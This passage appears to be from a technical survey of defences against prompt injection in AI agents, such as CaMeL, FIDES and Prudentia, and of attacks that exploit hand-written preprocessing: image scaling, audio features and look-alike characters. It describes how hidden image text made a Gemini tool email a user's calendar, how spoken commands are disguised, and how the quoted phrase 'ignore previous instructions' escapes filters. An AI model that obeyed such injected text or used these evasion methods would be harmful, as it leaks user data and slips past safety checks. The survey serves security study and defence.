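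1. The privileged model sees the user's request but none of the emails. It writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python: fetch the recent emails, summarise what they say about Project X, and send the summary to the manager.
2. The interpreter fetches the emails and stores them in a variable. The privileged model does not read them.
3. The quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the emails and returns a summary. The interpreter stores the summary with a tag that records where it came from and who may read it.
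4. Before sending anything, the interpreter gives the recipient, the text and their tags to a policy, a short piece of ordinary code that allows or denies the call.

The stranger's sentence reaches only the quarantined model, which may follow it but cannot send mail. The interpreter treats whatever that model writes as text for the summary. The plan has one command for sending mail, and the user specified the recipient. The private message therefore stays in the mailbox without any part of the system having to recognise the attack.

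This separation is not enough if the plan needs an address from an email. Suppose the user asks the assistant to write to Bob, whose address appears in one of the messages. The plan is correct, but the quarantined model has to extract the address, and the stranger's email could make it return a different one. The tags show that the address came from an untrusted source, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient blocks the call. The programmer Simon Willison proposed the two-model design in 2023, and Debenedetti's team added the tags because the design could not protect the data passed to a correctly chosen tool.

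### Labels that limit where data can go

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, also uses a quarantined model and fixed policies, but its planning model chooses each step as the work proceeds. Costa and colleagues give each piece of data an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can be the set of people allowed to read it. When the agent derives z from x and y, the label of z is

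ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

where ⊔ combines two labels into one at least as restrictive as either. The result is trusted only if x and y are both trusted, and only people who may read both can read it. If Ana, Ben and the user may read one email, and Ben, Carla and the user may read another, only Ben and the user may read a summary of the two.

Two policies use these labels:

- A consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the decision to take it and its details come from trusted data.
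- Data may go to a set of recipients R only if R ⊆ S, where S is the set of people allowed to read the data.

Designers can relax the first policy for particular details. For example, they might require an email to have a trusted recipient but let its text depend on untrusted sources.

The first policy would block most of an ordinary agent's useful work. Once the agent reads an untrusted email, the whole conversation becomes untrusted, so the agent can no longer send the summary. FIDES avoids this by replacing each untrusted field with the name of a variable. The planning model can pass that name to the quarantined model for summarising, then put the name of the result in an email, without reading the original text or the summary. The manager's address and the decision to send the email therefore stay trusted.

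Some tasks require the planning model to know what an email contains. It can open the variable that holds the email, but the conversation then becomes untrusted and the policies block later consequential actions. It can also ask the quarantined model a question with a limited set of answers, such as whether the email contains a meeting request. A hostile email can change the answer from "no" to "yes", but a single yes or no cannot carry new instructions, so a designer may let the agent act on it. CaMeL is stricter, because its plan cannot depend on what the tools return.

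### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in office work, travel, banking and messaging. The benchmark includes attacks planted in data that the agent reads. With GPT-4o as the language model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. FIDES allowed 21 with its policies switched off and none with them on. An ordinary agent with the same policies also allowed none.

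Two choices by the researchers helped produce these zeros. First, AgentDojo counted three successful attacks on FIDES with its policies on, but the researchers removed them after checking by hand for calls that the policies had blocked, actions that the policies permitted, and attacks that changed some text but not what the agent did. Second, they labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. The result is good evidence that the policies work when the labels are right, but a company would have to label its data without seeing the attacks first.

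The table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent, using GPT-4o | Office work | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, without policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Turning the policies on lowers the ordinary agent's average completion rate across the four areas from 84 to 42 per cent, and FIDES recovers 8 points of that loss. Many of the remaining failures are intended by the policies. Several banking tasks, for instance, require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policies should prevent when the file is untrusted. Other failures occurred because GPT-4o confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. With o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, FIDES completed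 68 per cent of the travel tasks instead of 41. Both models are now old, so the loss may be smaller with newer ones.

CaMeL appears to lose fewer tasks. According to Narisetty and colleagues, it completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, and no attack of the kind it was built to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output text. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) similarly reports that it eliminated nearly all the benchmark's attacks with comparable task performance. But CaMeL's figures come from o3, a stronger model than GPT-4o, so they do not show that its design loses fewer tasks than that of FIDES.

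### Fewer requests for approval

These comparisons assume that the undefended agent acts without asking the user for approval. Products such as Copilot Chat already interrupt the user before most consequential actions, so Kolluri and colleagues argue that a fair test should count the interruptions. If fixed rules show that an action is safe from injection, the agent does not need approval for it. The team ran four agents on AgentDojo with the model o3-mini.

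| Agent | Approvals needed, over all completed tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary, asks only when a policy fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES, asks only when a policy fails | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia, the team's own design, extends FIDES by telling the planning model about the labels and policies, so that the model can avoid opening a variable unnecessarily. It also lets the agent ask the user to endorse a piece of data as trusted. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. But if the user carelessly endorses a hostile email, everything in it becomes trusted. The team's security results assume that people refuse harmful requests.

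An agent under fixed policies can therefore do less than one that acts freely, but it can do more on its own than one that has to ask permission every time. The second comparison is the relevant one for a company that would never let an agent send money or email unsupervised.

### Wrong values in permitted actions

CaMeL and FIDES control what the agent does, but a learned model still supplies some of the content. In the Project X example, the stranger's email could contain an instruction for the quarantined model to leave out every delay. The plan does not change, the recipient is correct and the policies allow the call, yet the manager receives a false report. In the earlier formula g(h(x)), the quarantined model is h and the fixed code is g, which limits where h's error can go but does not correct it.

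Costa and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give the example of an email that produces an empty summary. A stricter policy could require the text to be trusted as well as the recipient, but then the agent could never send a summary that draws on a stranger's email. CaMeL is explicitly not meant to stop attacks that only change text.

The harm depends on which value the attacker can change. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay an invoice that arrived by email. One policy that Nikolaou and colleagues describe forbids a transfer if untrusted data influenced the recipient or the amount, which would stop the agent from paying any invoice this way. If the policy accepts an untrusted amount, the sender can choose how much the user pays. A fixed limit would cap the loss, but the amount could still be wrong.

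CaMeL's policies also examine only one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL with CaMeLoT, which checks the complete plan before any tool runs. For example, a security team might require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeLoT translates the plan into a set of states and searches for any path that reaches the disconnection without the approval. If it finds one, it returns that path to the planning model, which tries to repair the plan. This catches a missing step early, but it cannot catch a wrong value from the quarantined model, because that value does not exist until the plan runs. CaMeLoT also assumes that a loop may repeat any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

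All these checks depend on labels that can be wrong. Narisetty and colleagues note that a user may paste hostile text into her own request, which the system treats as trusted. They also report that the deployed version of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

### Indirect leaks

Narisetty and colleagues reviewed seven systems that control an agent's actions from outside the model, and concluded that most protect confidential data poorly. In their comparison, CaMeL, FIDES and one other system cover confidentiality, and the remaining four cover it in part.

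CaMeL and FIDES can still leak information indirectly. Suppose an agent reads a confidential message and books a large meeting room only if the message mentions a merger. Anyone who can see the room bookings may then learn about the merger, although the agent never sent them any of the message. FIDES's policies track data that the agent copies or summarises, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. Costa and colleagues chose this limit because blocking such inferences completely would essentially bar the agent from any publicly visible action after it reads anything secret. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two similar leaks in their own system.

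### Whether a model should make security decisions

Narisetty and colleagues argue that the gate, which makes the final decision to allow or block an action, must not be a model, because a guard model that reads hostile text is itself open to prompt injection. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) accept this objection in *Architecting Secure AI Agents* but argue that some security decisions still need a guard model, because fixed rules cannot express everything an open-ended task requires.

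Xiang and colleagues give the example of a programming agent that is looking for the cause of an error. Nobody can list in advance which files and logs it will have to read or change. A missing software package can also make the original plan useless. The agent then needs a new plan and often new permissions, and some part of the system has to decide whether the change serves the user or an attacker. They would give this decision to a learned model, which should see only a short, structured description of the proposed change, without the raw web pages or emails, and answer one narrow question about the change.

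They add that current benchmarks hide the need for such decisions, since only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a new plan or new permissions. CaMeL's 77 per cent may therefore be too optimistic for work that changes along the way. Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their own tests, finding that many defences do well on existing benchmarks by keeping outside information from the agent, but do badly on tasks where the agent has to act on what it reads.

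The disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Narisetty and colleagues describe tasks in which untrusted data must determine an action as the deepest open problem for fixed gates, and they find the usual solution, asking the user, unsatisfactory. The remaining dispute is over whether a model may help set the rules that a fixed gate then applies.

In Progent, fixed code checks every tool call against a list of permissions, but a language model writes the list and updates it during the task. Xiang and colleagues consider this unsafe because the model reads unrestricted text from outside. In a small test, Narisetty and colleagues aimed an adaptive attack at that model. Fixed attacks had succeeded 25.8 per cent of the time without Progent and 4.2 per cent with it, and the adaptive attack succeeded against Progent 2.6 per cent of the time. With Progent, the share of user tasks completed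 during the fixed attacks fell from 45.2 to 27.1 per cent.

This result does not refute Xiang and colleagues' warning. The test used one hand-written attack and eight user tasks in each of three applications. It also used a small language model that, in one application, ignored every injection even without a defence. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that their adaptive wording made the agent itself less likely to obey the injections, which would make Progent look stronger than it is. They work for a company that builds security tools on this kind of design, and their paper has not been peer-reviewed.

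Restricting what the judging model sees should make it harder to manipulate, but the structured description it receives may come from hostile text. If a web page recommends a malicious package with a plausible name, the judge sees a request to install a package that sounds legitimate. Xiang and colleagues treat this case as ambiguous and suggest that it may need a person or a company rule. It would be safer to let a model propose new permissions only within limits that it cannot change, such as a fixed list of approved packages. Some legitimate tasks would then fail, as they do with CaMeL.

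### Guard rails for web agents

An agent that uses a web browser reads untrusted material at almost every step. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested guard rails for such agents with hostile pop-ups on copies of ten websites. One group of agents saw only screenshots, while the other also received a list of the page's buttons and fields. Averaged over the defences, adaptive attacks succeeded about 92 per cent of the time against each group. Most of the defences were of little use even against fixed attacks, which succeeded about 90 per cent of the time without any defence.

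SnapGuard, the defence that did best against fixed attacks, relied mainly on an engineered measurement of how complex a screenshot looks. With SnapGuard in place, fixed attacks succeeded 24 per cent of the time against the screenshot agents and 16 per cent against the others. Adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knew about the measurement, raised these rates to 78 and 81 per cent.

DeAction is closer to the disputed kind of gate, because a learned model approves or blocks each action. Adaptive attacks succeeded against it 88 per cent of the time for the screenshot agents and 74 per cent for the others, which supports Narisetty and colleagues' distrust of such gates. But DeAction's model assessed the hostile screenshots directly, which Xiang and colleagues also advise against, so the benchmark does not test their proposal.

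After retraining on the hostile pages, one detector stopped every attack on those pages, but its false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1 per cent to 38.9 per cent for the screenshot agents and 76.7 per cent for the others. All the main results used one small open model as the agent, and a stronger model might resist more of the attacks.

Zhang and colleagues did not test any design like CaMeL or FIDES. Kolluri and colleagues tried Prudentia on WASP, a different web benchmark, where it stopped every attack without needing any approvals. Attacks on the ordinary agent succeeded 15 to 61 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the website. However, the only user tasks were posting a comment and voting for a post, and the agent could do both without reading what strangers had written.

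In that test, Prudentia labelled users' posts as untrusted and the website's own elements, such as buttons, as trusted. The pop-ups in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark also have buttons. If the labelling code wrongly labelled such a button as the website's own, the policy would allow the click. The guarantee therefore depends on hand-written code correctly identifying who supplied each part of the page.

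## Attacks that enter through hand-designed parts, and their repair

Most AI systems run hand-written code on an input before the model receives it. The code may shrink a picture, turn a sound into a list of measurements or split a text into numbered pieces. These steps discard or regroup information, so the model can receive something quite different from what a person sees or hears in the original.

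Let φ be this code and m the learned model, so that the system computes m(φ(x)). Suppose an attacker finds an input x that looks harmless, but that φ turns into the same numbers as a hostile input z. Then

m(φ(x)) = m(φ(z))

whatever m is. This is the earlier argument about g(h(x)) with the roles exchanged, so retraining the model cannot help while φ stays the same. HOG has a weakness of this kind, since its division step can give faint stripes the same numbers as bold ones.

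### How a picture can change when it shrinks

Image networks often accept only one size of picture, such as 224 by 224 pixels, so code shrinks larger uploads first. The simplest routine, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies some pixels and ignores the rest. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) gives the example of a 4 by 4 picture that shrinks to 2 by 2. Four of the 16 pixels determine the result, so an attacker can set the other 12 to anything.

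When the routine shrinks a picture of 896 by 896 pixels fourfold in each direction, it keeps one pixel in 16, so the network receives only 50,176 of the 802,816 pixels. An attacker can set those pixels to a picture of a dog and leave the rest showing a cat. A person then sees a cat with some faint specks, while the network receives a clean picture of a dog.

Xiao and colleagues developed a general version of this attack in *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019). If S is the picture that people should see, T is the one the network should receive and Δ is the change to S, the attacker solves

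minimise ‖Δ‖² subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε

The solution is the smallest change that keeps every pixel of the shrunken picture within ε of T. This also works on routines that average several pixels, provided they give most of the weight to a few. Xiao's team caused obvious errors in image services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent, although the providers did not reveal how they scaled pictures.

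*Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) points out that attackers don't need to know the model, its features or its training data. They do need to know the scaling routine and the final image size, but common software offers few options, and test pictures can reveal which one a service uses.

### Why some scaling routines resist

Quiring and colleagues found that two numbers largely determine how exposed a routine is. The scaling ratio β is how many times smaller each side becomes. The kernel width σ is how many pixels across the routine combines to make one new pixel. If both are the same horizontally and vertically, the share r of pixels that can affect the result has the limit

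r ≤ σ² / β²

The table applies this formula to the routines in OpenCV and TensorFlow, two widely used software libraries, in the versions that the team examined.

| Routine | Kernel width | Largest share of pixels used, fourfold shrinking | Largest share of pixels used, tenfold shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 6.25% | 1% |
| Bilinear | 2 | 25% | 4% |
| Bicubic | 4 | 100% | 16% |
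| Area | Equal to β | 100% | 100% |

An attacker can raise β by uploading a larger picture. Area scaling is unaffected because it takes the plain average of every block, whatever its size. A third library, Pillow, also widens its bilinear and bicubic kernels as β grows.

Quiring's team tested the attack on VGG19, an image network, and asked 36 people what they saw in the altered pictures. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, the participants missed most of the hidden pictures once the ratio exceeded 5, but with Pillow's bilinear and bicubic routines they always noticed them. The network still accepted most of the hidden pictures after Pillow shrank them, so Pillow's protection depends on someone looking at the upload.

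The team then designed two attacks specifically for area scaling. Both produced the desired result in the network every time, but they overwrote so much of the original that the hidden picture was visible in every case. This happened because area scaling makes each new pixel the average of a block of the original's pixels, so the shrunken picture looks much like the original seen from further away.

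Quiring and colleagues proposed a median filter for developers who have to keep a vulnerable scaling routine. The filter replaces each pixel that the routine will use with the median of the surrounding pixels. It stopped every standard attack and preserved the correct prediction for at least 98.9 per cent of unaltered pictures. A faster version, which uses a random neighbouring pixel instead of the median, preserved it for 89.1 to 98.0 per cent, depending on the routine. The researchers call the result a "rare success" for defences in this field and attribute it to the simple, well-defined structure of scaling.

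### Small changes that pass through the repair

This success was less complete than it seemed. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2021) considered an attacker who looks for a small change that fools the network and places it in the pixels that the scaling routine weights most heavily, instead of hiding a whole picture.

The team tested this on ResNet-50, another image network, with an attacker who saw only the final label. The table gives the share of ImageNet pictures on which one of their attacks succeeded within a small distortion limit. To compare pictures of different sizes, they divided the length of each change by the scaling ratio.

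| What the attacker exploited | Success after 10,000 queries | Success after 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| The network alone | 33.0% | 53.0% |
| Scaling and the network | 74.0% | 90.0% |
| Scaling and the network, with a median filter | 39.2% | 67.0% |

Gao and colleagues also tested the attack on Tencent's image service. With 3,000 queries, which cost $1.18 per picture, exploiting the scaling routine raised the success rate from 21.8 to 51.7 per cent.

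The median filter fails here because the attacker no longer has to move the median far. Suppose the neighbouring pixels have values of 90, 95, 100, 101 and 140, with a median of 100. An attacker has to change two pixels by about 40 levels each to raise the median to 140, but only one pixel by one level to raise it to 101. Three detectors that look for traces of hidden pictures also failed, because changes this small leave hardly any trace.

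The team correctly concludes that four of the five defences they tested still leave weaknesses that strengthen an attack, but the median filter removed most of the attacker's advantage. After 10,000 queries, exploiting the scaling routine raised the attack's success rate by 41 percentage points without the filter and by about 6 with it. After 20,000 queries, it raised the rate by 37 points without the filter and 14 with it.

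The random filter was the only defence that removed the advantage entirely, even against an attacker with full knowledge of the system. On average it gives every pixel in a block the same weight, so no pixels are especially good places to hide a change. Area scaling weights pixels equally by design, so the same reasoning should apply. Neither repair makes the network itself robust, and the attack on the network alone still succeeded for 53 per cent of pictures.

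### Hidden instructions in AI products

Konrad Rieck, a member of Quiring's team, said in an August 2020 press release from TU Braunschweig that nobody had yet reported a real attack of this kind. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, described how the company had used image scaling to deliver prompt injections. The pictures contained hidden text that appeared only when the product shrank them for its language model. The attack worked on Google's Gemini command-line tool, Gemini's web interface, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant and Genspark, among others.

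On the command-line tool, the hidden text made the model send a user's calendar data to an outside email address. This also required weak permission rules. The researchers had connected the tool to Zapier, an automation service, with a default configuration that approved every tool call without asking the user. If the tool had asked for confirmation, the user could have refused, even though the model would still have followed the hidden text.

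Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, and showing users the exact picture that the model receives. It considers the strongest defence to be a design in which text in a picture cannot start a sensitive action without the user's approval. It also warns against relying on the least vulnerable scaling routine. This seems to contradict Quiring's advice to use area scaling, but the company reports no successful attack on area scaling, and its attack tool covers nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling. A stronger reason for the warning is that a model may read faint text that a person overlooks, in which case the attacker does not need a scaling trick.

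These demonstrations by researchers show that some major products remained vulnerable five years after Quiring's team had published a repair. One obstacle is compatibility. *Decamouflage* (2020) argues that new scaling routines are likely to cause problems with existing ones in OpenCV and TensorFlow, and proposes a separate detector instead. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) reports that detectors can reliably recognise attacks that replace the whole shrunken picture, even when the attacker knows about the detectors.

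### Different sounds with similar features

Many speech recognisers convert sound into engineered features called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, which a learned model then interprets. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual steps.

1. Cut the recording into windows of 20 milliseconds.
2. Use a Fourier transform to express each window as a sum of waves, and keep only the strength of each wave.
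3. Group the frequencies roughly as human hearing does.
4. Put the strengths on a logarithmic scale.
5. Apply a cosine transform to get a short list of numbers.

Step 2 discards each wave's phase, which describes where the wave is in its cycle. The transform produces a number a + bi for each frequency, and the code keeps only its strength, √(a² + b²). For example, 3 + 4i and 4 + 3i both become 5. Many different sounds therefore produce the same strengths. Reversing a window in time changes the phases but not the strengths.

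Abdullah and colleagues used this to disguise spoken commands. They reversed many short stretches of a recording, so that it sounded like noise but the recogniser could still transcribe it. They also tried randomising the phases, speeding up the speech and adding high tones that recognisers filter out. In this attack the recogniser gets the words right, but the system wrongly obeys a command that its owner neither gave nor recognised as speech.

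The team tested ten speech recognisers and two systems that identify speakers. Seven of the twelve were proprietary, and the team used no information about any of the models. For every system, they found at least one disguised version of each phrase that it accepted. This is what the reported success rate of 100 per cent means. In one set of tests, about 80 per cent of the individual versions worked. The team also played commands to seven recognisers through a loudspeaker about 30 centimetres from the microphone. Six accepted 20 of 24 commands, although one of them needed less distorted versions, and the seventh accepted all 15 it was given.

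The same weakness could be exploited in so many models because their designers had chosen similar signal processing, which gives the models similar measurements. An attacker who understood this processing did not need a substitute model. A transfer attack on image networks, by contrast, depends on two models having learned similar patterns from data. However, the features of the disguised and original recordings are only approximately equal, and recognition failed when the distortion was too strong.

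The evidence about human listeners is weaker. Abdullah and colleagues listened to samples to find the most distorted ones, but they did not test whether participants could understand the commands. They based their claim that people would not understand the commands on published research about hearing. Their results also don't show whether a recogniser with learned features would resist the attacks. They describe Mozilla's DeepSpeech as having no predefined signal processing, but also say that it takes spectrograms as input, which a fixed transform normally produces.

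Repair is harder here than for image scaling. The researchers expect that changing the signal processing would make recognition less accurate, though they did not measure the loss. This is plausible because echoes and distance change the phases of a word without changing its meaning, so ignoring phase helps a recogniser in ordinary use. The alternative is to keep the features and add a separate check. One proposal looks for the very low tones that a loudspeaker produces but most voices do not. It might catch the attack, but it could also reject legitimate commands. A standard detector of human speech did not help, because it found speech in all 36 disguised recordings tested.

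### One text with two readings

Computers store each character as a number. The Latin letter "a" and the Cyrillic letter "а" look identical in most fonts but have different numbers. If an attacker replaces one letter in "ignore previous instructions" with a lookalike from another alphabet, a filter that searches for the exact phrase finds no match. The language model behind the filter may still interpret the phrase correctly from its context.

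Learned filters have a similar problem because they receive text through a tokeniser, a program that splits text into pieces from a fixed list and replaces each piece with its number. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) explains that look-alike and invisible characters can turn familiar words into unknown or incorrect pieces. *Fall of Giants* (2021) notes that an attacker can add as many invisible characters as necessary because readers cannot see them. A limit on visible changes therefore does not restrict this attack.

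*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) measured the effect of look-alike characters on a detector of AI-written text built from RoBERTa, a language network. The detector recognised every unaltered text. When the researchers replaced 5 per cent of the characters, about 15 per text, 13 per cent of the texts passed as human. When they replaced 20 per cent, 41 per cent passed, and replacing more did not raise this figure. The paper suggests that the look-alikes turned common pieces of text into rare or unknown ones. Rare pieces are the more likely explanation, because RoBERTa's standard tokeniser can break any character into bytes instead of marking it as unknown.

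A developer could convert every text to a standard form before passing it to both the filter and the model. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the numbering of characters, publishes lists of look-alikes that would help. But the characters used in these attacks also have legitimate uses. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), which studies how GPT models read source code, describes one that supports scripts written from right to left and another that keeps neighbouring letters from joining. Deleting the non-joining character would misspell many Persian words, and converting Cyrillic letters to Latin ones would corrupt Russian text.

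How much this repair limits a system depends on what the system is for. A form that asks for an account number can reject everything except digits, but a translation service has to accept almost any character. The service could convert a copy of the text for the filter and give the model the original, but the filter would then catch only the tricks that the conversion covers. The weakness lies in a hand-written rule and its cause is well understood, but a general-purpose system cannot fully remove it without losing function.

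### Why Google keeps signals that engineers can inspect

Two exhibits from the US government's court case over Google Search give Google's reasons for keeping hand-designed parts. Both are notes of calls with Google engineers, not transcripts. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), engineers hand-crafted almost every signal that Google used to rank pages. The stated reason is that Google then knows what to fix if anything breaks. The notes describe Microsoft's complex learned systems, by contrast, as hard to repair.

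"Hand-crafted" is a loose term here, because engineers fit a curve with statistical regression for most signals and only occasionally choose a threshold by looking at the data. In this report's terms, many of the signals are engineered features with learned settings. Google cares that engineers can see what each signal contributes. The U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) describes an internal tool that shows each search result's score on every top-level signal.

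Nayak also described an attack on one of these signals, which scored a page partly by how many others linked to it. Advertisers created large websites full of useless content to appear in search results and show advertisements. Google's engineers responded with new signals for page quality, but Kim, who had started the page-quality team 17 years earlier, said that people still complained about quality.

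The exhibits are better evidence of how Google explains its choices than of how well those choices work. Google was arguing that rivals could copy its ranking if a court made it share data, so it had a reason to emphasise its engineers' work. Its preference for hand-crafted signals is also not permanent. Nayak said the company was redesigning search from the ground up, with language models in a more prominent role.

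### Whether rules are easier to repair than models

Image scaling shows how well hand-written code can be repaired in the best case. Researchers identified the cause of the weakness, expressed it in a formula and found a scaling routine without it. Replacing the old routine protects every model that depends on it, whereas retraining protects only the model that is retrained. Retraining the Go program KataGo did not fully remove its weakness, and new adversaries found variations of it.

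Other cases fit this contrast less well. The median filter was a simple hand-written repair, but it still allowed smaller changes. Speech processing and character encoding have weaknesses that engineers understand well but cannot remove without drawbacks. Some defences for learned models also do more than move the problem elsewhere. The smoothed perceptual hashes and the monotonic malware classifiers have guarantees that hold within stated limits.

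People specified the important part of both guarantees, even though training set the models' parameters. Smoothing is a fixed procedure around a learned hash, and monotonicity is a restriction that engineers impose on training. A repair is therefore most dependable when someone can state what it prevents and show why, which is usually easier for a short piece of code than for an unrestricted network. For example, a developer can calculate σ²/β² for a scaling routine before anyone attacks it, but an ordinary trained network has no comparably simple formula, so its developer has to rely mainly on tests with known attacks.
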